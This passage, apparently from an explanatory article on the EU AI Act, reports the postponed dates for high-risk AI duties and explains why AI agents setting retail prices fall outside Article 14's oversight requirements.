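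These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment from 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. They will apply to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope.

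The Act's list of high-risk uses includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not ordinary retail pricing, so a shop that lets an AI agent set its prices will not have to comply with Article 14 in 2027. RepricerExpress's 2014 software would probably have fallen outside the Act entirely, because it followed fixed rules written by people.
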